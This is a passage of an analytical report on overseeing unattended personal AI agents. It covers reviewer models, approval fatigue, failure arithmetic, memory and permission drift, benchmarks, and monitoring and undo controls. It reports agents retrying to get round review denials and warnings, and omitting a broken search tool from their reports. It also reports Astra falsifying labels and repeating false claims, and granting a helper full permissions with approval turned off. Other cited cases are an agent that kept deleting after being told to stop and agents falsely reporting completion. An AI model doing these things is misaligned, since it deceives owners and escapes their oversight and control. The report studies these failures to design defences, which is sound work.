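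Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a similar weakness in the reviewer for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, the reviewer missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A home agent could make the same mistake with "Sort out the electricity bill", which might mean pay it, dispute it or file it. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

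The mistakes a reviewer can catch depend on what it reads. Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent therefore can't talk it into approving a payment, and instructions hidden in an invoice never reach it. But it can't check whether a payment's account number came from the invoice or the agent made it up. OpenAI's reviewer also receives relevant tool results, which should help it check such details but exposes it to whatever an attacker wrote in the invoice.

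OpenAI notes that Auto-review checks an action only when the agent requests to cross a boundary. If a developer's boundary covers only card payments, a purchase with store credit, like Annica Benning's, may go through without review.

An agent might also try to get around a denial. To test this, OpenAI started runs just after Auto-review had blocked an action. Sol tried to circumvent the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something very similar, while Astra never did. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. This limits retries, but it may also stop an unattended agent's work until its owner returns.

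### How many stops are false alarms

Suppose a family's agent takes 1,000 actions, of which five are improper. A reviewer with 90% recall catches 4.5 of the five on average. If it also blocks 2% of the 995 proper actions, that adds about 20 false alarms. So fewer than one in five of the actions it blocks are improper, even though both error rates seem low.

The general formula for the share of stops that are correct is

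rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

where r is recall, f is the rate of false blocks, and p is the share of actions that are improper. If the family switches to a better agent that makes only one improper action in 1,000, the same reviewer still produces 20 false alarms but only about 0.9 correct stops, so about one stop in 23 is correct. As agents improve, each question they ask is more likely to be unnecessary, and users have more reason to stop reading them.

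Anthropic's reviewer uses a fast filter to flag anything suspicious, then a slower check to reconsider what the filter flagged. Applying its published figures to the family's 1,000 actions, the filter alone would catch 4.7 of the five improper actions and raise about 85 false alarms. Both stages together would catch about 4.2 and raise four. Using the filter alone would therefore catch half an improper action more, but add about 80 false alarms. This may be worthwhile for opening the front door, but not for labelling receipts, so it makes little sense for a developer to use one setting for every action.

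These figures come from coding, and the 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't predict results for households. Errors can cluster here too, so if all five improper actions follow from one vague instruction, the reviewer may miss them all.

The harm from a false alarm depends on where the harness sends it. If the harness returns the block to the agent, the agent may find another way or leave the job undone, and the family may pay a late fee on a legitimate bill. If it sends the question to the user, the family loses a few seconds. At 100 actions a day, 24 stops per 1,000 would mean two or three questions a day, which seems tolerable. Requiring approval for every action, with no reviewer, would mean 100 questions a day.

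### What people do with the questions

The calculation so far assumes that a stopped action stays stopped. But if the harness refers the action to the user, she may approve it. People who get many of these requests tend to approve them with less and less attention, which is known as approval fatigue.

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked with the coding agent. Once in each session, the researchers replaced an ordinary approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it, while Anthropic's reviewer model blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

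The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes were just as low at the start. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that its reviewer would become the default in most Claude apps on individual and small-team plans. It noted that the data cover only Claude Code.

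Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.5% of requests if 995 of every 1,000 actions were proper. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before it starts work, which is a better clue. A plan describes the whole job in plain language, and the user reads it before anything has happened, so approving plans may suit a household better than approving individual steps. But approving a plan to renew the car insurance doesn't necessarily mean agreeing to the price.

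Some users avoid the questions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, sometimes because a session could involve hundreds of requests. In 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear. For example, a request to run a program called "setup" looks routine whatever the program does. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had permanently allowed every command beginning with "python", a programming language that can do almost anything on a computer.

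Programmers may behave differently from people managing a household. In Yan's study, 113 people from outside the software industry each supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight routine actions and asked about the other ten. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

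| Group | Questions per person | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model decided what to ask about | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set rules in advance | 10.9 | About 40% |

In the second group, the model had perfect recall because it asked about all seven excess actions, but users still approved 46% of them. If the family in the earlier example responded the same way, they would stop about 2.4 of the 4.5 improper actions that the reviewer caught. At the 13.6% rate of the testers in Anthropic's study, they would stop about 0.6. A developer that reports only its reviewer's recall is therefore reporting the best case for any action that a person then has to approve or reject.

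Fatigue doesn't explain Yan's results well. The people who answered the most questions blocked the most excess actions, and those who set their own rules blocked the fewest. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, although Yan didn't test this. The day had only 18 actions and the session took about 11 minutes, which is too short to show the effect of a month of questions.

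Some of those approvals may also have been sensible. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but few travellers would mind. Yan correctly counts this as going beyond the task, but a user who understands an action and approves it has authorised it. The approvals to delete an old work timesheet permanently are more worrying, because participants could not have recovered the file. No real money or files were at risk, and Yan added participants to the third group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison needs repeating.

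Better wording might help users notice the requests that matter. "Pay $84 to the electricity company? You already paid this bill on the 3rd" gives a user a reason to refuse, while "Allow payment tool?" gives her almost nothing to judge. Code should fill in the amount, payee and payment history from the bank's records, because an agent that has misread the bill would also describe the payment wrongly. A tester could show people a week of such requests, including a few for improper payments, and count how many payments go through after the users answer.

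## What changes when an agent runs for weeks

Most of the tests described so far stop when the agent finishes a job, but a household leaves its agent running. Over several weeks the agent takes far more actions than in a typical test, so even a rare failure is likely to happen at least once. Its persistent state grows, and a mistake saved there can affect every later session. The household's circumstances also change, while the permissions it gave the agent at the start stay the same.

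### A rare failure over a month

Suppose an agent takes 50 actions a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong. In 30 days it takes 1,500 actions. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1500 ≈ 78%

Failures build up here the same way wrong entries build up in a family's spreadsheet, but across everything the agent does. On average there would be 1.5 failures a month. For 95 months out of 100 to pass without one, the failure rate would have to drop to about one in 29,000 actions, roughly 30 times lower.

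Most of the 1,500 actions would do little harm if they went wrong. If only five of the 50 daily actions are consequential, such as payments and sent messages, the chance that at least one of those fails during the month is about 14%. This is a good reason to let an agent read a lot but make few payments. Reading errors can still cause harm, though, because an agent that misreads a bill can make a wrong payment days later.

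### Failures with a common cause

The 78% figure assumes that failures are independent, but here they cluster. If every failure comes from a bad note, and each bad note causes 15 wrong actions within the month, an average of 1.5 failures a month means one bad note about every ten months. The chance of any failure in a given month would then be about 10% rather than 78%, so a trial of a few weeks would probably miss the problem.

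*Claw-Anything* (2026), a benchmark for always-on personal assistants, ran each model three times on 200 tasks, which makes it possible to check how strongly failures cluster by task. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 34.5% of its attempts. It passed all three attempts on 20% of the tasks, compared with the roughly 4% (0.345³) expected if every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent. It passed at least once on 53.5% of the tasks, compared with 72% expected under the same assumptions. GPT-5.5 evidently handled some tasks reliably and failed others almost every time.

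A family's jobs mostly repeat, so this clustering affects its risk. An agent that records the electricity bill correctly in January will probably do so in February, so for a fixed routine the 78% is probably too high. But the routine will change. If the electricity company redesigns its bill in June, the agent may misread every bill from then on, and after five months of correct records the family will have no reason to check.

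### How much a clean test proves

If an agent's true failure rate is p per rollout, it gets through 100 independent rollouts without a failure with probability (1 − p)^100. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

An agent that fails 3% of the time would still get a perfect score in about one such test out of 20. Dividing three by the number of rollouts gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. The 3% limit on the 500-email test of dots comes from this calculation.

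Even a low failure rate adds up when an agent runs every day. If each rollout represented a day, an agent with a 3% failure rate would have a 60% chance of failing at least once in 30 days. A test with no failures is not evidence that the rate is this high, but it cannot rule it out.

To support the target of one failure in 29,000 actions at the same confidence, a tester would have to observe nearly 88,000 independent actions without a failure. Running the same ten tasks thousands of times would reach that number, but the actions would not be independent because the runs would share the same bills, contacts and instructions. They would show that the agent handles those ten tasks well, but not how it would handle a different one. For an agent that will manage one family's accounts for a year, testing a variety of tasks is at least as important as increasing the number of runs.

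### What the agent carries forward

OpenClaw loads its saved files into the model's context at the start of every session, and the agent rewrites those files as it learns. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a study of deliberate tampering, divides the files into knowledge, identity and capability. An ordinary mistake can also persist in them. The mistakes in this table are invented examples.

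| Part of the state | What OpenClaw keeps there | A mistake that could persist |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Facts it has learned, and the owner's preferences and habits | An account number that the electricity company has stopped using |
| Identity | The agent's persona and values, a profile of the owner, and operating rules | "Don't ask about small purchases", saved after the owner said it about one shopping trip |
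| Capability | Scripts the agent can run, with instructions for using them | A script that reads only the first page of a bill |

A wrong operating rule can do more damage than a wrong fact, because the rule applies to every task while the fact affects only the tasks that use it. The rule in the table would also stop the agent from asking questions that might have exposed other mistakes. Wang and colleagues point out that a script can run on the owner's computer without the model reading its code, so switching to a better model may not fix a faulty script.

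A mistake in an agent's saved state can also appear better supported over time. Suppose the agent saves the wrong account number for a plumber and pays an invoice to it. The next month, it finds the number in both its notes and the payment history. The two records agree only because the agent used the number in its notes to make the payment. An agent that looks for confirmation in its own records would become more certain of the number with each payment.

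An agent's state can also lose information, as may have happened to Summer Yue's instruction to only make suggestions. The longer an agent runs, the more often its harness has to shorten its history, and the owner can't easily tell which instructions are still there.

As a possible defence, Wang and colleagues told the agent to be cautious about editing its knowledge and identity files and to wait for the owner's approval. On average, the share of malicious changes that reached the files fell from 87% to 5%. But the share of legitimate updates that were saved, such as a note of a contact's details, fell from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model. The agents became reluctant to save anything, without getting much better at telling good updates from bad ones. An owner could presumably approve the good updates herself, but that would add to the questions she already has to answer.

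Another option is to clear the agent's memory regularly. *π-Bench* (2026) suggests what would be lost. It simulates five users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, and gives each 20 linked sessions with an agent. Every session starts with an incomplete request. For example, the user might want a file named according to a convention agreed in an earlier session but not mention it. The agent's proactivity score is the share of these unstated needs that it meets or asks about before the user has to spell them out. A separate completeness score measures whether it finished the work correctly.

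The researchers then ran only the last task in each group of linked tasks, without the earlier sessions. Across the three models they tested this way, proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 points, with GPT-5.4 dropping from 78.5% to 64.9%. Completeness fell by only 2.5 points, because the simulated user eventually supplied whatever the agent had missed. A real owner who is at work or asleep can't do that, so an unattended agent without its memory might do worse than the completeness score suggests. Clearing the memory to remove the bad account number would also remove the instruction never to book anything on Thursdays.

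### Permissions that go out of date

Suppose a woman is having her bathroom renovated and tells her agent to pay the plumber's invoices as they arrive, up to $200 each. The work ends in May. In July, the plumber sends an invoice for $150 by mistake. The agent finds a clear instruction, a familiar name and an amount under the limit, so it pays. It read her instruction correctly, and nobody manipulated it. She meant the permission to cover only the renovation, but she didn't say so because it was obvious to her at the time.

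It is easier for an agent when a user withdraws a permission explicitly, for example by writing "stop paying the plumber", than when the agent has to work out that the permission no longer applies. The appendix on dots in GPT-6 Astra's system card describes tests of both situations.

In the first test, each episode contained one task, and something outside the agent changed partway through. The change might withdraw a permission or alter what the user had authorised. To pass, a dot had to adapt correctly, for instance by pausing an action it was no longer allowed to take. OpenAI reports that dots passed 45 of 49 episodes (91.8%). With so few episodes, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%.

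The 45 passes included all 17 episodes in which a permission changed explicitly. That is encouraging, but 17 successes are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 16%. OpenAI says the limits of the task were somewhat ambiguous in the four episodes that dots failed. The grader may have been too strict there. But the July invoice is ambiguous too, and permissions in a household are more often like that than like a formal withdrawal. When OpenAI varied the limit on how much the model could reason, the pass rate stayed between 92.2% and 93.3%, so extra reasoning didn't noticeably help.

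Each episode had a single task, so this test shows whether a dot notices a change while it is working, but not whether it would remember the change several weeks and many tasks later.

A second test comes closer to that. Each episode consisted of one task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, all in the same persistent environment. What the dot was allowed to do often changed between tasks without the user saying so, so it had to infer the current limits from business records, earlier decisions, context, common sense and its confirmation policy.

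OpenAI found no severe breaches, such as serious exposure of information or substantial losses. Moderate violations, in which a dot went beyond the intended task without a severe outcome, occurred in 8.6% of samples with five intervening tasks and 19.7% of those with ten.

The violation rate may have risen mainly because the longer chain gave the dot more opportunities to go wrong, not because the dot became more likely to commit a violation on each task. If every block of five tasks carried the same independent 8.6% risk, two blocks would produce a violation in about 16% of samples, which is not far from 19.7%. The distinction matters little to an owner, since a dot with regular work could receive ten tasks in a day or two. OpenAI found that violations in the longer chains became less common when it enabled explicit reasoning budgets.

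OpenAI describes moderate violations as actions that a reasonable user might not strongly object to, such as editing a shared document or carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. Some of these would be harmless, but people vary in what they mind. The leak of Shane Mac's bank balances involved a similar carry-over. Carrying over information that would be harmless in a simulated office can be embarrassing in a family, for example if the agent includes it in a message to an ex-husband.

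OpenAI also tested whether misleading notifications could push dots into drawing unsupported conclusions or taking inappropriate actions. The dots had to check the evidence and stay within what the user had authorised. None of the 151 tasks produced misaligned behaviour, a result consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2%.

These tests used workplace tasks, and businesses often have records of when a project closed or who approved a payment. The bathroom renovation may have left no such record. A harness could reduce the problem by storing each permission with an end date or a condition, such as "until the bathroom is finished, and no later than 31 May". After that date, the payment tool would block the payment, whatever the agent had concluded about the invoice.

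### A year on a test clock

Testers can't wait a year for each result, so they use simulated time, as Vending-Bench does. OpenAI used it more narrowly when it tested Astra for dots, to see whether the model would behave differently with a longer time budget, a setting that guides how long dots work. For example, a model with plenty of time might keep trying to get around an obstacle when it should stop.

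OpenAI reran several of its existing tests with time limits ranging from four minutes to one year. In each run the model had a deadline, a clock it could check and a way to wait. One test placed a warning in front of an action and counted how often the model tried to get around the warning. Another disabled the search tool, gave the model tasks that normally require a web search, and counted how often the final answer didn't mention that search was unavailable.

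| Simulated time budget | Tried to get around a warning | Did not mention the broken search tool |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 17.2% | 3.0% |
| 30 minutes | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| 4 hours | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| 1 year | 15.0% | 2.5% |

The budget made little difference to either result. Astra also completed none of the prohibited actions that the Auto-review reviewer had blocked, at any of the four budgets. So a distant deadline didn't seem to make the model more persistent or less honest in these tests.

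In the warning test, Astra tried to get around the warning in about one run in six, however much time it had. OpenAI says the test mainly covers low-stakes situations and runs without the additional controls in its products, many of which would plausibly stop such attempts. The result still gives owners reason to doubt that a written warning will reliably stop an agent.

The one-year results need particular caution. OpenAI notes that this setting was further from Astra's training conditions and that Astra spent less simulated time on its tasks. The slightly lower rate of getting around warnings may therefore mean only that Astra did less.

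Even a model that used its whole budget would not have gone through a year of ordinary use, because the budget changes the deadline and the time on the clock but not the task. When the model waits for three simulated months, no electricity bills arrive, no cousin changes her address, no bathroom gets finished, and the model does not accumulate three months of notes, some of them wrong. During a real year, the developer would probably replace the model at least once, and the new model would inherit the old one's notes. OpenAI's one-year test can show how a model behaves when it has a lot of time, but not how hundreds of earlier sessions would affect it.

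### Benchmarks built around longer tasks

*VibeLifeBench* (2026), from the Chinese social-media company Xiaohongshu and Evolvent AI, comes closer to weeks of real use because events occur as simulated time passes. It has 200 tasks in areas such as travel, renting a home and personal finance, and the median task covers 29 simulated days. In one task, the agent plans a 20-day trip to Japan for a user and her parents. The mother's passport will expire too soon, the father needs a doctor's letter for his insulin, and a scammer sends an email asking for a visa fee. The user mentions none of these problems, so the agent has to discover them and remember them throughout the task.

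About a fifth of the 7,453 scripted events happen without any message to the agent. For instance, a flight's status changes to "delayed", and an agent that only responds to messages would keep using the old arrival time. A simulated year of waiting doesn't include such changes.

All seven models scored poorly, with average scores ranging from 21.1% of the available credit for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 32.5% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra was not among them. Each model's pass rate on the checks fell by between 10 and 15 percentage points from the first third of the timeline to the last third. Claude Opus 5's fell from 52.0% to 37.7%.

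The number of simulated days in a task had almost no correlation with its score (+0.02). A quiet fortnight makes a task longer without adding much to do. The late drop may instead come from errors that carried forward, since an agent that overlooks a flight delay in week two will probably have the wrong hotel dates in week four. The test's designers may also have put harder checks near the end. The published averages can't separate these explanations.

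*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests how well unattended agents wait for an event and respond to it. In a typical task, the agent must watch a jobs page and apply when a suitable role appears. The benchmark has ten imitation web apps, including email, a calendar and share trading. In 20 of its 100 tasks, the awaited event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end.

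Tasks last up to ten minutes by default. When the researchers extended them to 40 minutes, the way the agent waited had a large effect on completion and cost. One version of the harness had a tool that paused the agent for a fixed time, after which the model had to inspect the page again. The other had a tool that checked the page every second and called the model only when something new appeared. GPT-5.4 completed 56 tasks at a median cost of $4.65 each with the first tool, and 69 at a median cost of $0.48 with the second. In many of the failures with the first tool, the agent gave up too early. In some of the ten-minute runs, it reported that it had finished while acknowledging that the event it was waiting for had not occurred.

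An owner who receives such a report may stop watching for the event herself. Forty minutes is also far shorter than the waits a household would delegate, such as for a refund or a doctor's appointment. A companion article, *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, acknowledges that the timing of events is artificial and that no task yet requires the agent to catch something brief, such as a momentary dip in a share price.

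*Claw-Anything* covers a longer period, but its agents don't act throughout it. Software generates more than three months of simulated activity beforehand, and the agent then performs one task using that history. Together with the contents of the connected apps, the history averages about 190,000 words. The test therefore measures whether an agent can find what matters in a long record, not whether its own mistakes accumulate. Scores fell as the history grew longer and as tasks involved more services. The most common failure was finding the relevant information but not taking the right action. In one comparison, agents passed 25.9% of tasks that a user had asked for and 6.7% of those in which they had to notice the need themselves.

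| Benchmark | Time covered | Connected services | Does it grade harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *π-Bench* | 20 linked sessions per simulated user | 187 tools, covering seven everyday apps as well as files and the web | No: it scores proactivity and completeness |
| SentinelBench | 10 minutes, or 40 when stretched | One app per task, from a set of ten | No: it scores success, reaction time and cost |
| *Claw-Anything* | One task, with over three months of history | 10.1 per task on average, 18 at most | The main results give no separate figure for harm |
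| *VibeLifeBench* | Median of 29 simulated days, about 111 at most | Median of 7 per task, 12 at most | Yes: it checks safety and the limits of the agent's authority |

The last column matters because an agent can succeed and still do damage. In one SentinelBench task, the user asks the agent to tell him when unread messages appear in three more chats. He tells it not to open any of the chats, because his contacts would see that someone had read their messages. Under the benchmark's rule for such tasks, the agent passes if it reports after the third chat has changed, so an agent that opened every chat could apparently pass too.

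VibeLifeBench is the only one of the four that clearly grades whether an agent keeps to such limits. Its tasks specify what the agent may do alone, what it must ask about and what it must never do, and they include tempting shortcuts such as sending a passport scan to an unfamiliar address. Safety checks carry the most weight, so an agent can't make up for a leak by completing many small jobs. Claude Opus 5 passed 34.8% of the authorisation checks, the highest share of any model tested.

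The agent didn't necessarily overstep its authority in the other 65%. The high-weight checks usually require it to leave a lasting record, such as a note or a calendar entry, so it could refuse a fraudulent payment and still fail for not writing it down. The researchers also assigned checks to categories by searching for keywords in their names, a method they call indicative rather than exact. These percentages don't measure how often the agent actually sent the passport scan, which a family would want to know.

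The work in VibeLifeBench is also sparser than it sounds. Claude Opus 5 averaged 316 tool calls per run, including simple lookups, or about 11 per simulated day in a task of median length. The services include banking, email and shopping but no home devices. Each run starts from a prepared situation, so the agent's mistakes in one task can't affect the next.

None of the four benchmarks ran an agent for weeks of real time, as Agents of Chaos did with its mostly prompted agents.

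π-Bench's method for measuring the value of memory could also isolate the harm from a long run. A tester would give the same tasks to a new agent and to one that had already worked for a simulated month, with the same model, accounts and permissions. During that month, some bills would change layout and some permissions would lapse without notice. If the older agent then made more unauthorised payments or sent more messages to the wrong people, the difference could not be due to harder tasks. The tester could then delete the older agent's saved notes and rerun the tasks to see how much of the harm came from those notes.

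## Monitoring, stopping and repairing

Even an agent that did well in tests will make some mistakes over months of use. The household then has to find each mistake, stop it from continuing and repair what it can. The household can't do this reliably if the only record is the agent's own report of its actions.

### Records the agent did not write

A program separate from the agent should monitor money by fetching the bank's list of transactions and comparing it with the agent's ledger. It has to check each list against the other, because checking only the ledger's entries would miss any payment the agent didn't record. If the ledger contains an $84 payment that the bank's list doesn't, the payment may have failed or still be on its way. If the bank's list contains a $150 payment that the ledger doesn't, money has left the account without the agent recording it.

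Card payments can take days to settle, and the final amount may differ from the first one, as when a restaurant adds a tip. So the monitor should wait a few days before treating a mismatch as an error, though it can report a payment to a new recipient immediately. The bank's list also leaves out anything that doesn't pass through the bank, such as Annica Benning's store-credit purchase, which would appear only in the shop's records.

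For email, the best record is the mail server's log of what it sent, to whom and when. The sent folder is weaker evidence, because an agent that can delete email can also delete it from there. Holders of free personal accounts usually can't see the server's log, but some mail services can send a copy of every outgoing message to a second mailbox, which the agent should not be able to open. A monitor that checked only email would have missed the false police tip, which went through a web form, and Shane Mac's bank balances, which went through Slack.

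For those channels, the harness's log of tool calls may be the only record. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent showed its user a trace of its reasoning and actions, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. OpenAI keeps that agent's browsing history and screenshots until the user deletes them. Deleting a chat also deletes its screenshots, so an owner in a dispute with a shop should save copies before deleting the chat. A screenshot of a "payment successful" page doesn't prove that the bank paid.

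The monitor should read a home device's state from the device itself, not from the agent's list of commands. Even then, a lock may report that its bolt is extended while the door stands open, so a family that worries about the door also needs a sensor on the frame. The monitor also needs a history of changes with their times, because if the agent unlocks the door at noon and somebody locks it at five, a check at six finds nothing wrong. If the agent uses the owner's login, that history won't show which of them unlocked the door. Giving the agent its own login, where the product allows it, fixes this.

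### Why the agent's summary is not enough

An agent's summary can be wrong because the agent made a mistake it didn't detect, or because the summary omits a problem the agent did detect. OpenAI's broken-search test measures omissions by counting how often a model doesn't mention that it couldn't search.

GPT-6 Astra failed in 1.6% of runs at its maximum reasoning setting and in up to 3.3% with the simulated time budgets. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 77.8%, nearly fifty times Astra's 1.6%. When OpenAI first described the test, it put Sol's failure rate at only ten times Astra's. OpenAI has updated some of its alignment tests since then, which may explain the difference. The models ran without the instructions against deception that OpenAI includes in its own products, so failure rates in those products may be lower.

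In a household, the equivalent would be a broken bank connection. The owner asks whether there were any unusual payments this week, and the agent replies that it found none, without mentioning that it couldn't read the account. If an agent runs into one broken connection a day and fails to mention 3% of them, the owner won't hear about roughly one a month. It would be more dependable to add a few lines of code to the harness so that every report includes a line such as "Bank last read successfully: Tuesday, 7:00", which the model can't leave out or reword.

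The test is also easy, because the model gets clear evidence that the tool is missing. An agent that misreads $84 as $48 gets no such evidence of its mistake, so even an honest summary would contain the wrong figure.

Asking an agent whether it is sure of its work is not an independent check, because the same model answers. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task, and Astra falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs. But OpenAI reports that when testers asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction.

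### Limits and delays

Spending limits cap the losses that may need repairing. The most a family can lose is roughly the daily limit multiplied by the number of days before someone stops the payments. If the limit is $200 a day and the family reconciles its accounts once a month, it could lose about $6,000, so a monthly limit is worth adding too.

The agent must not be able to raise the limit. According to Ubank's *Fraud and Scam Protection*, the Australian bank caps daily online transfers, but customers may be able to use its app to raise some limits temporarily, to as much as $100,000. An agent that can operate the app might be able to raise them too. Like an approval check, a limit needs to cover every way of paying. Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet require the user's approval and a biometric check, but according to Tom's Guide, a dot can also make approved purchases with cards saved on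 shops' websites.

A cap of ten emails a day would have limited the repeated replies in Agents of Chaos, and it would stop an agent from writing to 40 plumbers. It would not prevent a single bad message, such as the false police tip. A cap doesn't work for locks either, because one wrong unlocking is enough to cause harm. For a thermostat, a temperature range is more useful, with a minimum that keeps the pipes from freezing.

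Delayed execution means holding an action for a set time so that somebody can cancel it. It works for bank transfers, deletions and emails that aren't urgent, but not for switching off a stove after a smoke alarm or opening the door for a plumber waiting outside.

Banks already delay some payments to stop fraud. The Straits Times' *How bank combines AI and human intervention to stop scams*, an article sponsored by the Singaporean bank DBS, says DBS holds transactions for 24 hours when money leaves an account unusually fast, and notifies the account holders immediately. In one case, scammers had persuaded a doctor to transfer half a million dollars. The bank's system flagged the transfers in less than a minute. An analyst couldn't reach the doctor but reached his wife, a joint account holder, and the couple agreed to stop the transfers. The receiving bank froze the funds before anyone could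 withdraw them.

DBS chose a case that went well, but the case still shows that a delay works only if someone can respond in time. When the owner is on a flight, the agent needs a second person to contact. The harness also needs a rule for when nobody responds. It should cancel a payment to a new recipient, but it can reasonably pay a bill that the family pays every month. Before carrying out any delayed action, the agent should check that the action still makes sense, because a plumber who was free on Thursday, for example, may have taken another job while the email was waiting.

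Slack lets large organisations do something similar with messages. An administrator can set rules that hide a suspicious message until a reviewer restores or deletes it. But Slack's ready-made rules detect card numbers, national identity numbers and access keys. They would probably have missed a message with Mac's account balances and Netflix charges, although an administrator could write a rule for such messages.

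### Alerts and revoking access

An alert shortens the time before someone acts, but it has to reach the owner through a channel the agent doesn't manage. If the bank emails a warning about a new payee, an agent tidying the inbox may archive it as routine. Ubank texts a one-time code when a customer adds a payee and sends a notification when someone adds a new device to the account. The code could stop an agent from adding a payee by itself, unless the agent can read the owner's texts.

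Once the owner knows something is wrong, a message asking the agent to stop may not be enough, as Summer Yue found when her agent kept deleting emails. The stop control should act on the harness, so that no further tool calls run, whatever the model writes. The owner can then revoke the agent's access by disconnecting its apps, changing any password it has used, logging out its open sessions and removing its saved cards.

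Revoking an agent's access prevents new actions but doesn't reverse old ones, and some old instructions keep running. A payment scheduled at the bank will still go out, and a stored automation may still turn on the heating at five every morning. The provider may also keep copies of the owner's data, as Instinct reportedly did with Claire Vo's emails.

Agents can also set up other agents. OpenAI reports that, in a simulation of work inside the company, a user asked Astra to create an hourly helper for a coding project. Astra gave the helper every available action across its chat, source-control and task connections, and turned off approval for individual actions. Such a helper might keep running after the owner disconnects the agent that created it. A good stop control would therefore list everything the agent had set up, including helpers, scheduled payments and home automations, and let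 the owner cancel it all at once.

### Undoing and compensating

Undoing an action puts things back as they were. This works for a spreadsheet entry, a thermostat setting, a calendar appointment or a deleted email that is still in the bin. The harness should save the old value before every change so that it can be restored. If the agent sets the heating to 20 °C, the log should also show the previous setting of 17 °C.

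Undoing a wrong entry may not be enough if the agent has already used it elsewhere. Suppose the agent wrongly records the electricity bill as $48, calculates the month's spare money from that figure and emails the result to the owner's husband. Someone then has to correct the entry, redo the calculation and send a second email.

When nobody can undo an action, the owner can sometimes compensate for it with a new one, such as a refund request, a correction or a replacement booking. This usually depends on other people. Benning avoided a no-show fee because the restaurant agreed to waive it. A correction sent to a plumber may arrive too late. Some harms cannot be repaired by any later action, such as Mac's colleagues learning his bank balance or a death in a fire.

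An agent can make damage worse while trying to repair it, as when Ash reset its whole email setup to get rid of one message. So the agent should propose a repair and wait for approval, except in an emergency. Developers can make repairs easier by having the agent archive emails instead of deleting them, write drafts instead of sending messages, and choose refundable bookings when the extra cost is small.

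### Choosing which actions to check

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls made through Claude's developer API. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

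At that rate, an agent that takes 300 actions a week would take two or three irreversible ones, few enough for its owner to check them all. But nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, so a personal agent that writes emails all day would probably take a higher share of irreversible actions. The 73% is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Humans were involved in 67% of tool calls for complex work, compared with 87% for the simplest tasks.

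In Claude Code, experienced users approved fewer steps but interrupted the agent more often. New users let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it about 750 times. New users interrupted in 5% of turns, and experienced users in around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. The owner of an unattended agent isn't there to interrupt it, so she has to check some of its work afterwards.

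Suppose she checks a random 5% of 300 weekly actions, which is 15, and two of the 300 are bad. She misses both if they are among the 285 she doesn't check, so her chance of finding at least one is

1 − (285/300 × 284/299) ≈ 9.8%

If two bad actions occur every week, she will wait about ten weeks on average before finding one. For a 90% chance of finding one in a single week, she would have to check 205 actions.

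She can do better by choosing which actions to check according to their risk. Suppose 30 of the 300 actions are consequential, such as payments and sent messages. The table compares three ways of using the same 15 checks, assuming she recognises any bad action she checks.

| Where the two bad actions are | 15 random checks | 15 checks of consequential actions | 12 checks of consequential actions and 3 of others |
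|---|---|---|---|
| Both among the consequential actions | 9.8% | 76% | 65% |
| One in each group | 9.8% | 50% | 41% |
| Both among the others | 9.8% | 0% | 2.2% |

Checking only the consequential group works best if the important mistakes are there, but it cannot find a bad note that will cause a wrong payment next month. The mixed approach would catch fewer of those mistakes but keeps a small chance of finding unexpected problems. Random checks also let the owner estimate the agent's overall error rate, but slowly, because 15 a week for a year would find about five of the 104 bad actions. Whichever approach she chooses, code should pick the actions to check, because an agent that doesn't recognise a payment as risky would leave it off the list.

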